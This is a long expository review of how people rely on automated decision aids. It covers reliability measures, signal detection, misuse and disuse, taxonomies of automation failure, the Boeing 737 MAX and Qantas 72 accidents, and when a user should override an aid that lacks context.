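# Why Highly Reliable Automated Aids Still Err: Missing Context, Compromised Systems and Degraded Sensors

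## Reliability and reliance: the basic concepts

An automated decision aid gives a person information, an alarm or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested one such aid, Caskade, on 72 psychology students. Each student steered a ship on a screen while another vessel approached. Sixteen seconds into a trial, Caskade gave its advice, usually a left or right turn, and the student then had eight seconds to choose a manoeuvre. Caskade recommended the correct direction in 28 of the 32 trials that called for a turn. The students knew that the aid was good but imperfect, and nobody told them how good it was.

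In an earlier experiment by Wickens and colleagues with a similar task, the aid was correct 87% of the time and participants followed it 71% of the time. When they followed it, the ships passed each other at more than twice the distance as when they didn't. Participants would probably have done better to follow the aid more often, but following it every time would have meant turning the wrong way in about one trial in eight.

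Air traffic controllers, soldiers, drivers and doctors use similar automated aids. These aids can err because an algorithm ignores a fact that changes the right answer, a sensor loses precision, or someone has tampered with the system. Studying whether the source of errors matters to users, or only their frequency, requires a way to count errors and a way to describe what people do with the advice they receive.

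Reliability is the share of an aid's outputs that are correct over a stated set of cases. For Caskade's turns, it is 28 out of 32, or 87.5%. An aid that detects events such as faults or tumours can make two kinds of error: false alarms, which are warnings when nothing is wrong, and misses, which are failures to warn when something is wrong.

The usual names for the user's errors, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who described misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as its neglect. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* applies the terms more narrowly to a single piece of advice, so that misuse is accepting incorrect advice and disuse is rejecting correct advice. Research on AI mostly calls the same errors over-reliance and under-reliance, as the survey *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does.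 *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Automation bias can lead to misuse. A person with this bias uses an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. Misuse can also occur without automation bias, as when someone accepts wrong advice after an honest check fails to reveal the error.

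Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's capabilities and actual performance. If an aid's performance varies with conditions, calibrated trust must vary with it. Reliance does not automatically follow trust. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which changes in an aid's reliability affected people's trust more than twice as much as their dependence on the aid.

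### Two curves and a threshold

Signal detection theory describes how a person or a machine makes yes-or-no judgements from noisy evidence. For example, in a task from Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, eighty students played factory inspectors who judged products by the length of bars on a screen. Intact and faulty products had different average lengths, but lengths varied within each group. If faulty products tend to be longer, a graph of the lengths has a bell curve for intact products on the left and one for faulty products on the right. Where the curves overlap, a given length could belong to either group.

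An inspector has to set a threshold and reject every product beyond it. Moving the threshold to the left rejects more faulty products but also more good ones, so misses fall and false alarms rise. Moving it to the right does the reverse. As long as the curves for good and faulty products overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

What would reduce both is a greater separation between the curves. The measure of that separation is d′ ("d-prime"), the gap between the two averages in standard deviations of the noise:

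d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of events that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that do. Sensitivity, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of a normal curve. The formula assumes two normal curves of equal width. A d′ of 0 amounts to guessing, and *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes a d′ of 5 as near perfect. The aid in that paper's experiments had a d′ of 3, which makes it correct 93% of the time if the threshold is midway between the curves. Extra sensor noise widens both curves and lowers d′ even if their means stay the same. Moving the threshold changes the mix of errors but not d′.

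### What a single reliability figure hides

An aid's reliability percentage depends on which cases are counted. Conflict Probe is an American air traffic control tool that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) calculated its reliability for the Federal Aviation Administration in *Separation Management*. Most pairs of aircraft have no conflict to predict, so the correct output is silence. The tool's reliability was above 72% when they counted a large set of these correct silences and below 39% when they counted none. Their review of earlier experiments also lists an aid, from a 2003 study by Hitchcock and colleagues, that was 95% reliable although it missed 60% of the events and 60% of its alarms were false. The events were so rare that correct silences far outnumbered all other outcomes.

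An average can also hide differences between conditions. If 90% of cases are ordinary, and an aid is correct in 99% of those but only 59% of the unusual ones, its overall reliability is 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.59 = 0.95. In 1,000 cases it makes 50 errors, 9 in the 900 ordinary cases and 41 in the 100 unusual ones. Its conditional reliability, the share of outputs that are correct under a particular condition, is 99% in ordinary cases and 59% in unusual ones, so the 95% average is not its reliability in either condition.

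This affects when the user should follow the aid. Suppose that the user, working alone, would be right 80% of the time in both kinds of case. Always following the aid gives 95% correct decisions. Following it in ordinary cases and ignoring it in unusual ones gives 97%, which removes about two errors in five, but only if the user can recognise an unusual case. The aid's overall reliability also depends on the mix of cases. If unusual cases grow from 10% to 40% of the total, for example because of winter fog, it drops to 83% even though the aid has not changed.

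The value of an alarm depends on one more number, the base rate, which is how common the event is. Consider an aid with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Sensitivity here has its medical meaning, the hit rate, and not d′; specificity is the share of non-events for which the aid stays silent. If the event occurs in 1% of cases, 10,000 cases divide like this:

| | Event (100 cases) | No event (9,900 cases) |
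|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 hits | 495 false alarms |
| Silence | 5 misses | 9,405 correct silences |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are true, which gives a positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are true) of about 16%. Silence is correct 9,405 times out of 9,410. The aid is 95% reliable overall, but a broken aid that never sounded would score 99%.

People find it hard to judge how likely a positive result is to be correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example of breast cancer screening. With 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity and a base rate of 1%, only about 7% of women with a positive mammogram have cancer. Physicians asked for that figure often give the sensitivity instead.

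A stricter threshold would make the alarms in the table more believable. With the same d′ (about 3.3), a threshold that cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% lowers the hit rate to about 83%. The 10,000 cases then produce 83 true alarms and 99 false ones, so 46% of alarms are true, but the aid misses 17 events instead of 5. Designers of safety systems usually do the opposite. Wiczorek and Meyer describe a fail-safe approach in which designers set thresholds very low to miss as few events as possible, and most alarms are false. Operators then respond more slowly and less often, which researchers call the cry wolf phenomenon.

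### Too little reliance and too much

People rely more on better aids, but still tend to rely on them less than the aids' performance warrants. Pharmer and colleagues conclude from earlier work that this shortfall grows as reliability rises.

Bartlett and McCarley measured how far people fall short of the best possible use of an aid. Their participants judged whether speckled images contained more orange or more blue, sometimes alone and sometimes with the 93% reliable aid. They were told the aid's reliability and saw after every trial whether they had been right. In the first experiment they were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid. Always following the aid would have given 93%. Combining the two judgements ideally would have done better still, because the aid and the person made their errors independently. The best weighted average of two independent judgements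 has a sensitivity (d′) of √(d′person² + d′aid²), which comes to about 3.6 here, and the participants reached roughly 2.5. Two further experiments gave nearly the same result.

People also follow bad advice, sometimes for the same reasons they follow good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with an AI that was right in 75% of trials. The AI combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the car's specifications, and some participants saw both of these next to the overall advice. When the two assessments agreed, seeing them made participants follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, although agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct. Seeing the two assessments had no effect when they disagreed.

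The two findings are compatible because disuse can happen only when the aid is right and misuse only when it is wrong. For example, a user might be unable to tell correct advice from wrong and override a 95% reliable aid a fifth of the time. In 1,000 cases, this user would reject correct advice 190 times and accept wrong advice 40 times. Most of these mistakes are under-reliance, but the user still accepts four out of five of the aid's errors. Greater trust would reduce the needless rejections but let more errors through, so reducing both requires the user to get better at telling correct advice from wrong.

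*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with two AI systems, found that under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. Teams missed 3.9% of opportunities to take correct help, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, the share of teams that gave up a correct one rose above 10%.

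Wiczorek and Meyer found both disuse and misuse in a single experiment, applying the terms to each aid as a whole. The students had a d′ of about 1.7 on their own, and one aid was designed to be better (2.6) and the other worse (1.05). The students relied too little on the better aid and kept using the worse one. Feedback after each decision increased reliance on the better aid but did not reduce reliance on the worse one. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat the job as teamwork and give each partner a share regardless of ability. Some of the reliance on the worse aid may have been sensible, since a weaker aid still adds information if it is independent of the student. The square-root formula gives a d′ of about 2.0 for a student and the worse aid together, although it assumes graded evidence and this aid showed only a red or a green bar.

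Circumstances probably also affect whether people rely on an aid too little (disuse) or too much (misuse). Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, review evidence that people expect automation to be flawless, so a few errors lead them to underestimate its reliability. They also describe complacency, in which users of a highly reliable aid stop monitoring it. A laboratory task like Bartlett and McCarley's favours disuse because the evidence is on the screen and the aid errs about once in fourteen trials, with feedback each time. Misuse seems the likelier danger for a ship's crew, who have other duties and may go a long time without seeing the navigation system fail.

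### The 70% threshold

In an often-quoted 2007 analysis, Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be before people do better with it than without it. They gathered 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, between people with an imperfect aid and people with none. They scored each comparison mainly by whether the aid had made performance significantly better or worse, and fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), and below that point an aid was more likely to hurt than to help.

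Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis on 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of a significance score. Their crossover was at 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability accounted for only 24% of the variation in benefit. Only two of the 12 studies had found any harm from an aid. Both came from the same research group and used similar flight tasks, and without them there would be no crossover to estimate. In one of the other studies, a 67% reliable aid for visual search produced very large gains.

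Zhang and colleagues still cite a critical range of 70–75%. In their own shape-sorting experiment, people gave correct answers no faster with an aid that was 82% correct than with no aid, and more slowly with one that was 50% correct. A universal threshold is implausible because an aid's usefulness depends on how well its user would do alone, how common the event is and how serious each type of error is. Wickens and Dixon also analysed only tasks in which users could see the raw data, so their figure does not carry over to aids that users cannot check. The aid that is 95% reliable on average is only 59% reliable in its unusual cases, so an overall figure above 70% does not guarantee that an aid meets the threshold in every kind of case.

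## What counts as an imperfection, and how its sources are classified

A reliability figure shows how often an aid is wrong but not why. To explain why, engineers distinguish three things that people confuse in ordinary speech: a cause, the state it produces inside a system, and the wrong result that reaches the user. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, calls these the fault, the error and the failure.

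A failure occurs when a system does not deliver correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or suspected cause of the error. In an example from *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018), poor lighting (the fault) causes a mistake in a robot's face recognition (the error), and the robot then behaves wrongly (the failure).

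The chain can stop before it reaches the user. A fault may lie dormant until a particular input activates it, as when a flawed line of code handles only a rare kind of case. An error may also disappear when the system overwrites the bad value, or do no harm because a backup component supplies a good one. An external fault, such as radiation or an intruder, can usually do damage only through a vulnerability, which is an internal fault. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intruder who exploits a software flaw with physical interference that enters an unshielded device.

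Human factors researchers mostly use "error" for the wrong advice itself, as when an aid makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. Engineers would call those failures. Users see only the failures, and different faults can produce the same wrong advice.

### Broken, or working as designed

An aid can fail even when every part of it works. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what a system is meant to do, not against its written specification, because the specification may be wrong. If an aid meets its specification but its advice is still unacceptable, it has a specification fault. The designers may have left something out when they described the conditions of use, and may learn of the omission only from its consequences. People can also disagree about whether such an event was a failure.

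van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, describe a case from an incident in which a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, failed on a Boeing 737 MAX. Designers had installed a device that opens the flight deck door automatically when cabin pressure drops. The pressure dropped and the door opened, but it slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. The device had done what its designers intended, and they had not foreseen where the door would end up.

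Van Paassen and colleagues take the operators' point of view and regard any loss of support or wrong behaviour as a failure of the automation, wherever it began, because operators care whether the automation does its job. This includes acting on a bad sensor reading, although a manufacturer could argue that the sensor is not part of the automation proper. Their definition seems right for decision aids too, since the user receives advice and not the components that produce it. Honig and Oron-Gilad also include behaviour that designers intended but people did not expect. This is too wide for measuring reliability, because correct advice that surprised its user would count as a failure.

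An imperfection, then, is any condition that makes some of an aid's advice wrong, whether or not a part has broken.

### Three sources of wrong advice

A decision aid takes measurements and infers its advice from them. The measurements may be poor, or the inference may omit something that matters even when the measurements are sound. Someone may also have deliberately altered the measurements or the inference.

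A collision-avoidance aid for ships, like Caskade, might wrongly recommend a left turn for several reasons. If heavy rain scatters its radar readings, so that successive measurements of the other ship's position disagree, the problem is a loss of sensor precision. If a misaligned antenna shifts every reading the same way, the problem is sensor bias. The readings might also be accurate but the algorithm might ignore the shallow water to the left, in which case it is a context-insensitive algorithm. If someone has fed the aid a false position or changed its software, it is a compromised system.

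These problems need different remedies. Averaging more readings reduces noise but not bias, and no improvement to the radar will give the algorithm the depth of the water. With tampering, an attacker can also choose when the aid errs and in which direction, so its past record may be a poor guide to its later performance.

The scheme's categories overlap because poor measurement and incomplete inference describe where an error enters, whereas tampering is defined by intention and can happen in either place. A storm and a jamming transmitter, for example, might produce equally noisy readings. Avižienis and colleagues avoid this problem by describing every fault from eight viewpoints, including whether it is natural or human-made, whether it affects hardware or software, and whether anyone meant harm. Eight two-way distinctions allow 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. Their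 classification is more exact, but few experiments could compare 31 kinds of fault, and few users could learn to tell them apart.

The three sources do not cover some problems, such as breakdowns and correct advice that arrives too late to use. If the power fails and the screen goes blank, the user at least knows that there is no advice. A dead alarm is more dangerous because its silence looks the same as an all-clear. This is a silent failure, a loss of performance with no sign that it has happened.

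Confusing interfaces are also missing. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, gives aviation examples in which flight crews had an incomplete or incorrect understanding of what the automation was doing. He argues that the interface should show, among other things, the automation's goal, whether it is nearing its operating limits and whether its data are valid. According to van Paassen and colleagues, autopilots are a common source of such confusion because they have many modes and often switch between them automatically under complicated conditions. A confusing interface could mislead the user even when the aid's conclusion is right.

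Finally, some wrong advice is not caused by any fault. For example, if good and faulty products overlap in length, even a perfect measurement of length cannot tell them all apart. This could be classified as an omission if a second measurement would separate the products better, but such a measurement may not exist.

### The dispute over "automation failure"

Researchers who study how people work with automation have also argued about what counts as an automation failure. The argument began with "The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure", an article by Skraaning and Jamieson in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Part of the background was a dispute over one of their own experiments, which tested professional operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and found little support for the prediction that people cope worse with failures when more of the work is automated.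 Critics replied, among other things, that a relief valve had failed in the experiment, not the automation. Whether the experiment was evidence about automation failure therefore depended on what the term meant.

According to Cooke's summary in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Skraaning and Jamieson consider a definition limited to the failure of the automation itself too narrow, and one that covers any human misconception about automation too broad. They proposed three categories in between. Elementary automation failures are isolated breakdowns, such as a programming error or a loss of power. Systemic automation failures arise from the interplay between equipment, logic and functions, for example when automation works as designed but receives inaccurate data from a failed part elsewhere. Human–automation interaction breakdowns are mismatches between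 the design and the people who use it, such as hidden modes. They put slips and misconceptions by people and organisations in a separate group, outside the problems that automation induces.

Van Paassen and colleagues proposed an alternative based on Jens Rasmussen's three levels of human behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is practised, continuous action, such as steering. Rule-based behaviour is recognising a familiar situation and applying a stored response. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of how the world works, which people need when no stored response fits. In automation, sensing and continuous control correspond to skills, and the conditions that trigger actions correspond to rules. Van Paassen and colleagues found nothing that corresponds to knowledge-based reasoning in the automation of 2024, even in advanced self-driving systems. Their judgement fits rule-driven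 flight software better than today's AI models, which can reason through unfamiliar problems.

They derived four classes from this comparison. Basic failures are breakdowns in sensing, data transmission or actuation, and correspond to failures of skill. In design-induced failures, which correspond to failures of rules, the automation does what its designers programmed, but in a situation they did not foresee. Coordination failures occur when people cannot observe, understand or override what the automation is doing, as when a car brakes for no visible reason and the driver cannot quickly override it. Systemic failures occur when several automated functions interfere with each other or compete for the operator's attention.

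The two systems use similar words but divide the cases differently:

| What goes wrong | Skraaning and Jamieson | van Paassen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The automation loses power | Elementary | Basic |
| A faulty sensor feeds working automation | Systemic | Basic |
| Automation operates in conditions outside its design | Systemic | Design-induced |
| An autopilot enters a hidden mode | Interaction breakdown | Coordination |
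| Automated functions work against each other | Systemic | Systemic |
| Someone tampers with the system | No category of its own | No category of its own |

The second and third rows are the important ones for anyone who wants to know whether the source of wrong advice matters. Skraaning and Jamieson put a bad sensor and an ill-fitting design in the same category, so an experiment that compared their categories could miss a difference between the two. Van Paassen and colleagues keep them apart, but their levels do not explain all of their classes. In a rejoinder to fifteen commentaries, Skraaning and Jamieson pointed out that basic and design-induced failures match skills and rules well, but that coordination and systemic failures have no clear level.

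Several of the other commentaries objected that Skraaning and Jamieson's categories overlap. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, gives the example of operators who do not know the automation well because they were inadequately trained. Skraaning and Jamieson classify this under human and organisational slips, but a better interface might have let the operators learn on the job, which would make it an interaction breakdown. Chiou suggests replacing the exclusive categories with labels that can overlap. Another commentator asked how hidden faults in the automation's logic differ from hidden modes of operation. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that designers usually create hidden modes on purpose, however unwisely, whereas logical faults are unintended. This distinguishes the two categories, but operators cannot observe what the designers intended.

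Critics also complained that the taxonomy mixes causes with effects. For instance, it lists switching automation off by accident as a human slip, although a badly designed interface may have caused the slip. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that a taxonomy sorts things and does not model their causes, and that simple chains of cause and effect describe complex accidents poorly.

A more serious objection was that nobody had shown people respond differently to the different categories. One critic cited Gawron's 2019 review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents, in which the type of automation problem made no clear difference to the outcome. Accident records are weak evidence here because they mostly leave out cases where the crew recovered without trouble. Still, Skraaning and Jamieson accepted that the evidence was missing and said they were running simulator experiments on systemic failures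 to test this. Some commentators doubted that the cause matters much to an operator who first has to regain control.

The widest disagreement was about where the system ends. Cooke wanted to include the whole organisation of people and machines, because a single failure often spreads through many parts of it. Chiou asked who decides that a system has failed to meet expectations: its own evaluators, the courts or society at large. She also warned that the term used after an accident affects who is blamed. Investigators are led to look at the technology if it is called an "automation failure" and at the operator if it is put down to "human performance challenges", and neither term helps to hold an organisation or a regulator to account. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that if every undesired outcome counts as an automation failure, the term no longer refers to anything an experiment can test.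 They have a point about experiments, but accident investigators have no reason to accept the same limit.

Their rejoinder included a revised taxonomy. They accepted that it should have included designers' lack of foresight from the start, and they reworded some entries to avoid seeming to blame operators. Human and organisational slips stayed in a separate group. They also noted that entries become harder to understand as they cover more variations, and that details such as weather may not carry over from one industry to another.

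The original aim was to make experiments more realistic, and there was little dispute about this. No commentator defended the usual practice, in which the automation suddenly stops working or errs at random, and one admitted that his own research had used random errors. Kanaan and Donmez used the taxonomy to classify 93 automation failures from research on driving. In most, the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode, and only two studies had used a systemic failure. Driving research had thus paid very little attention to bad sensor data and designs that do not fit the situation, although both are prominent in the best-known aviation accidents.

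### The Boeing 737 MAX

An accident can have several contributing factors, so a failure may not have a single source. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on Qantas flight 72, defines a "contributing safety factor" as an event or condition without which the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have been less serious. An event or condition also qualifies if another contributing factor would probably not have arisen without it.

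Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, flown by Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. MCAS was not a decision aid, because it acted on its own, but a bad measurement and an incomplete rule can combine in the same way to make a decision aid give bad advice. MCAS was meant to counter a weakness in the aircraft's stability close to a stall, when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. According to Van Paassen and colleagues, it activated when the measured angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) exceeded a threshold, the autopilot was off, and the flaps were fully retracted. It then applied 8.5 seconds of nose-down trim, and repeated this for as long as the conditions held.

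On both flights the sensor indicated a high angle of attack from the beginning, but MCAS stayed inactive until the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted. Until then each aircraft accelerated and climbed normally, which would hardly be possible in a continuous stall. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that a person who could see the sensor's signal and knew how aircraft fly would have concluded that the sensor was wrong. The pilots' instruments did not show that signal, and MCAS did not check it against the aircraft's speed or climb before activating.

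Both the sensor and the rule contributed under the ATSB's test. MCAS would not have activated if the reading had been correct, and probably would not have if the rule had compared the reading with the rest of the flight data. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the fault was in the sensor and the vulnerability was in the rule. The sensor's error was bias rather than imprecision, because its readings were consistently too high, so averaging more of them would not have helped.

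After Boeing's redesign, MCAS activates only if the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors agree within 5.5 degrees, and only once in each episode of high readings. This deals with the failure of one sensor. But two sensors that erred in the same direction by similar amounts would still pass the comparison, and the new conditions do not check whether the aircraft is climbing normally, which would imply that it is not stalling.

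The sensor and the rule together do not fully account for the crashes. Boeing's designers and test pilots had expected crews to treat an MCAS malfunction as runaway trim, for which they had a checklist. But the same sensor also fed other systems. It lowered the captain's altitude reading by more than 200 feet and the airspeed reading by 13 knots, and it set off a low-airspeed warning and the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall. The crews were already dealing with several conflicting alarms when MCAS activated. Cooke adds that Boeing had failed to draw attention to the new automation and its expected behaviour. The three-source scheme covers the bad reading and the incomplete rule, but not the missing information or the number of alarms.

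### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its flight control computers suddenly pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. The accident injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

Unlike MCAS, these computers compared data from several sources. Three units supplied the aircraft's speed, attitude and angle of attack. Normally the computers averaged the angles from units 1 and 2. If either angle differed greatly from the other two values, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. The ATSB found that this method was very effective but could not cope with repeated spikes from one unit that were 1.2 seconds apart, because a new spike could get through just as the stored value expired.

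The spikes came from unit 1. Its processor probably labelled the value of one quantity as another, such as an altitude as an angle. The unit sent the false air data on as valid, and its built-in tests were not designed to detect this kind of problem. The investigators never established the trigger. They considered software bugs, hardware faults, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and judged each unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have struck a chip, but there was too little evidence to tell.

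ATSB attributed the accident to the combination of the faulty unit and the limitation in the flight control software. Van Paassen and colleagues likewise describe it as a basic error combined with a failure in algorithm design. This accident, too, therefore had more than one source, and the faulty unit is itself hard to classify. Its measurements were correct but wrongly labelled, which is different from ordinary sensor noise. No context was omitted, and ATSB found no sign of tampering. The case fits the three-source scheme only if "measurement" includes everything that happens to the data before the algorithm uses them, such as labelling and transmission. An attacker who swapped the same labels could have given the computers identical data, and the case would then count as tampering only because of the attacker's intent.

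Both parts of the accident were extremely rare. The ATSB knew of three occurrences of the data fault in more than 128 million hours of unit operation. It knew of no other case in which the software limitation had led to a pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests had failed to reveal the limitation. The system was close to perfect by any overall measure of reliability, but its protection against bad data depended on the spikes not arriving 1.2 seconds apart.

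## Algorithms that leave out relevant context

On Qantas flight 72, a faulty unit sent the flight control computers false data. An aid can also give wrong advice when its data are accurate and it works as designed, because the right answer depends on something its algorithm ignores. Researchers who study planning software call this brittleness. In *Weasel*, a paper about a military planning aid, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder say brittle behaviour occurs when a parameter that the system does not model affects the solution. They expect some of it in every decision aid, since every model simplifies the world.

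*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) lists four origins of brittleness. Designers cannot foresee every situation. They may knowingly use an oversimplified model because a better one would cost too much, take too long or exceed the available technology. They may misjudge how the system will behave in certain situations, or make a mistake when they build it. A deliberate simplification should be the easiest to manage, because the designers know what the aid leaves out and could tell its users.

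### How the context goes missing

Sometimes an automated aid errs because it never receives a relevant fact. Nystrom (2020), in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, points out that automated clinical decision support works mostly from the patient's electronic health record, and that gaps in the record can bias its recommendations. For example, a doctor may learn in conversation that a patient has stopped taking a drug that the record still lists. Until somebody updates the record, even a perfect algorithm would give advice as if the patient were still taking the drug.

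An algorithm may also leave out the user's preferences. Nystrom's example is a navigation app that accounts for distance and time but not for a driver's preference for scenic routes. The fastest route can be wrong for that driver, even though a test that scored the app on journey time would count it as correct.

In other cases the aid receives every fact its rule requires, but the rule does not hold in the current conditions. A formula that sets a drug dose by body weight might work well for adults but badly for infants, whose bodies clear the drug at a different rate. The weight and the arithmetic are both correct, but the aid does not check whether the patient is an adult.

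A machine-learning model derives its rules from examples, so it can pick up a cue that predicts the answer only in those examples. Suppose one hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, and its images look slightly different from the others. A model trained on this hospital's images could learn to treat that difference as a sign of disease. It would score well there, even on images the developers had held back for testing, because those images contain the same cue. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, it would produce many false alarms.

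*Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) describes this pattern in deep learning systems, which can be remarkably competent in typical situations and then fail abruptly after a seemingly incidental change. These systems can also be "confidently wrong", with no sign of the error in their output.

Finally, the world can change after developers finish an aid. Machine-learning researchers call it distribution shift when the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. Sometimes only the mix of cases changes, as when winter fog makes unusual cases more common, and the aid stays as reliable as before in each kind of case. But if the relationship between the facts and the right answer changes, the aid becomes less reliable in cases that look the same as before. For example, a new treatment might change which patients deteriorate, which would make a model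 that predicts deterioration less reliable. Users would then have to relearn when to trust the model.

### Testing an aid somewhere else

Medical researchers look for these weaknesses through external validation, which means testing a prediction tool on patients from another place or a later period. This is a harder test than holding back some of the original data, which share the same cues and omissions as the rest. But a lower score at a new hospital does not prove that the tool is flawed. Jensen and colleagues note that a new environment can make the task itself harder, so that even an ideal system would do worse. They therefore describe a system as more or less robust than an alternative. If an aid's accuracy drops from 90% to 80% at a new hospital while the accuracy of unaided doctors drops from 85% to 70%, the aid is less reliable there but more useful, because its lead over the doctors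 has grown from 5 to 10 percentage points.

If neither hospital records the missing fact, external validation also cannot show how reliable the aid is when that fact applies. Finding such cases takes a deliberate search. Nystrom criticises manufacturers for testing decision support mainly in ordinary scenarios that show it at its best, and recommends simulations designed to reveal when, how and where it could fail.

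Jensen and colleagues distinguish three ways to make a system robust, each of which has limits when context is missing. An invariant system behaves the same regardless of conditions, as when a self-driving car drives the same way in any lighting. A responsive system adjusts to what it detects, for instance by slowing down on a snow-covered road, but it can't respond to snow it can't detect. An adaptive system learns from experience, so it needs feedback on its errors. Where none of these works, designers usually rely on a person to notice the problem and overrule the aid, which Smith et al. call the typical "safety valve".

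### When a person should override

An aid can be highly reliable overall and still usually err when it lacks relevant context. Suppose an aid recommends routes for ambulances but does not receive news of road closures. It is correct 98% of the time in the 95% of cases where closures don't matter, but only 30% of the time in the 5% where they do. Its overall reliability is still 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 94.6%.

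The ambulance controller listens to the radio and notices 80% of the relevant closures. Having noticed one, the controller chooses a correct route 70% of the time. In ordinary cases the controller's own choices are correct 80% of the time. The controller also makes mistakes about closures, and sometimes overrides the aid because of one that doesn't exist or doesn't matter. The result depends on how often this happens. In 100,000 cases:

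| What the controller does | Correct in 95,000 ordinary cases | Correct in 5,000 closure cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 93,100 | 1,500 | 94.6% |
| Overrides, with false suspicions in 5% of ordinary cases | 92,245 | 3,100 | 95.3% |
| Overrides, with false suspicions in 15% of ordinary cases | 90,535 | 3,100 | 93.6% |

The controller notices 4,000 closures, and overriding the aid in those cases gains 1,600 correct decisions. If the controller has false suspicions in 5% of ordinary cases, the 4,750 needless overrides lose 855 correct decisions, which leaves a net gain. At 15%, needless overrides lose 2,565, and the controller would do better to follow the aid every time. The break-even rate is about 9.4%. The controller spots closures equally well in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from false suspicions. They matter so much because ordinary cases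 outnumber closure cases by 19 to 1.

For a single decision, the useful number is p, the probability that the suspected closure is real and relevant. Overriding increases the expected number of correct decisions if

p × (u₁ − a₁) > (1 − p) × (a₀ − u₀)

where u₁ and a₁ are the user's and the aid's accuracy when the missing factor applies, and u₀ and a₀ are their accuracy when it does not. Here the condition is 0.40p > 0.18(1 − p), so p must exceed 31%. At the lower rate of false suspicion, 4,000 of the controller's 8,750 suspicions are correct, or 46%. More than half the overrides are therefore needless, and the policy still pays. At the higher rate only 22% of suspicions are correct.

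The threshold changes if some errors are worse than others. If an ambulance stuck at a closure does five times as much harm as an ordinary wrong turn, overriding is worthwhile whenever p exceeds about 8%, and even the more suspicious controller should override. A quick check can also help more than a general policy, because a radio call that confirms or rules out the closure moves p close to 100% or 0%.

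In this example, the source of the errors matters as well as their frequency. A second aid could also be 94.6% reliable but have errors that occur at random, at the same rate in every kind of case. A controller whose own choices are correct at most 80% of the time should never override this second aid, however many closures they hear about over the radio. Overriding the first aid improves accuracy only because its errors are concentrated in cases that the controller can recognise.

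### How selective use can lower accuracy

People often overrule an aid without a particular fact in mind, simply because they know it is imperfect. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen calculated how much this can reduce accuracy in their late-1980s paper *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* In their example, the aid is correct 70% of the time and the user, working alone, 60%. The user considers each piece of advice and accepts half, but can't tell good advice from bad. After rejecting advice, the user has less time to solve the problem and is correct only 40% of the time. The combined accuracy is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 55%, worse than either the aid or the user alone.

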